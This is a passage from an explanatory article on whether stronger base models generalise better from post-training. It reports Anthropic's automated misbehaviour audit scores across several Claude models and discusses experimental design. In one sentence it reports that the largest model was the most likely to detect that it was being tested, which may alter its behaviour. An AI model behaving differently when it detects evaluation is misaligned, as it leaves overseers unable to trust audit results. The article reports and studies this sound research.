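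Anthropic has published a related result for much larger models. It post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same period, then used an automated audit to score how often each one misbehaved. 机器之心 reports that the scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable as the base models became larger and stronger. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a stronger base generalises better from training in good behaviour. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which alone may improve a model's behaviour. The audit measures conduct, not ability, so it can't show whether Fable also gained more in mathematics or coding.

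A fuller test would try every combination of several base models and post-training recipes, as Patel and Han did with datasets and pretraining recipes. In their small experiment, the effects of dataset and recipe were largely independent. If the same held for base models and post-training, a developer could estimate each stage's contribution separately and add them. Otherwise, they would have to test a new post-training recipe on the base model it was meant for, because results on a smaller or older one would understate the gain.
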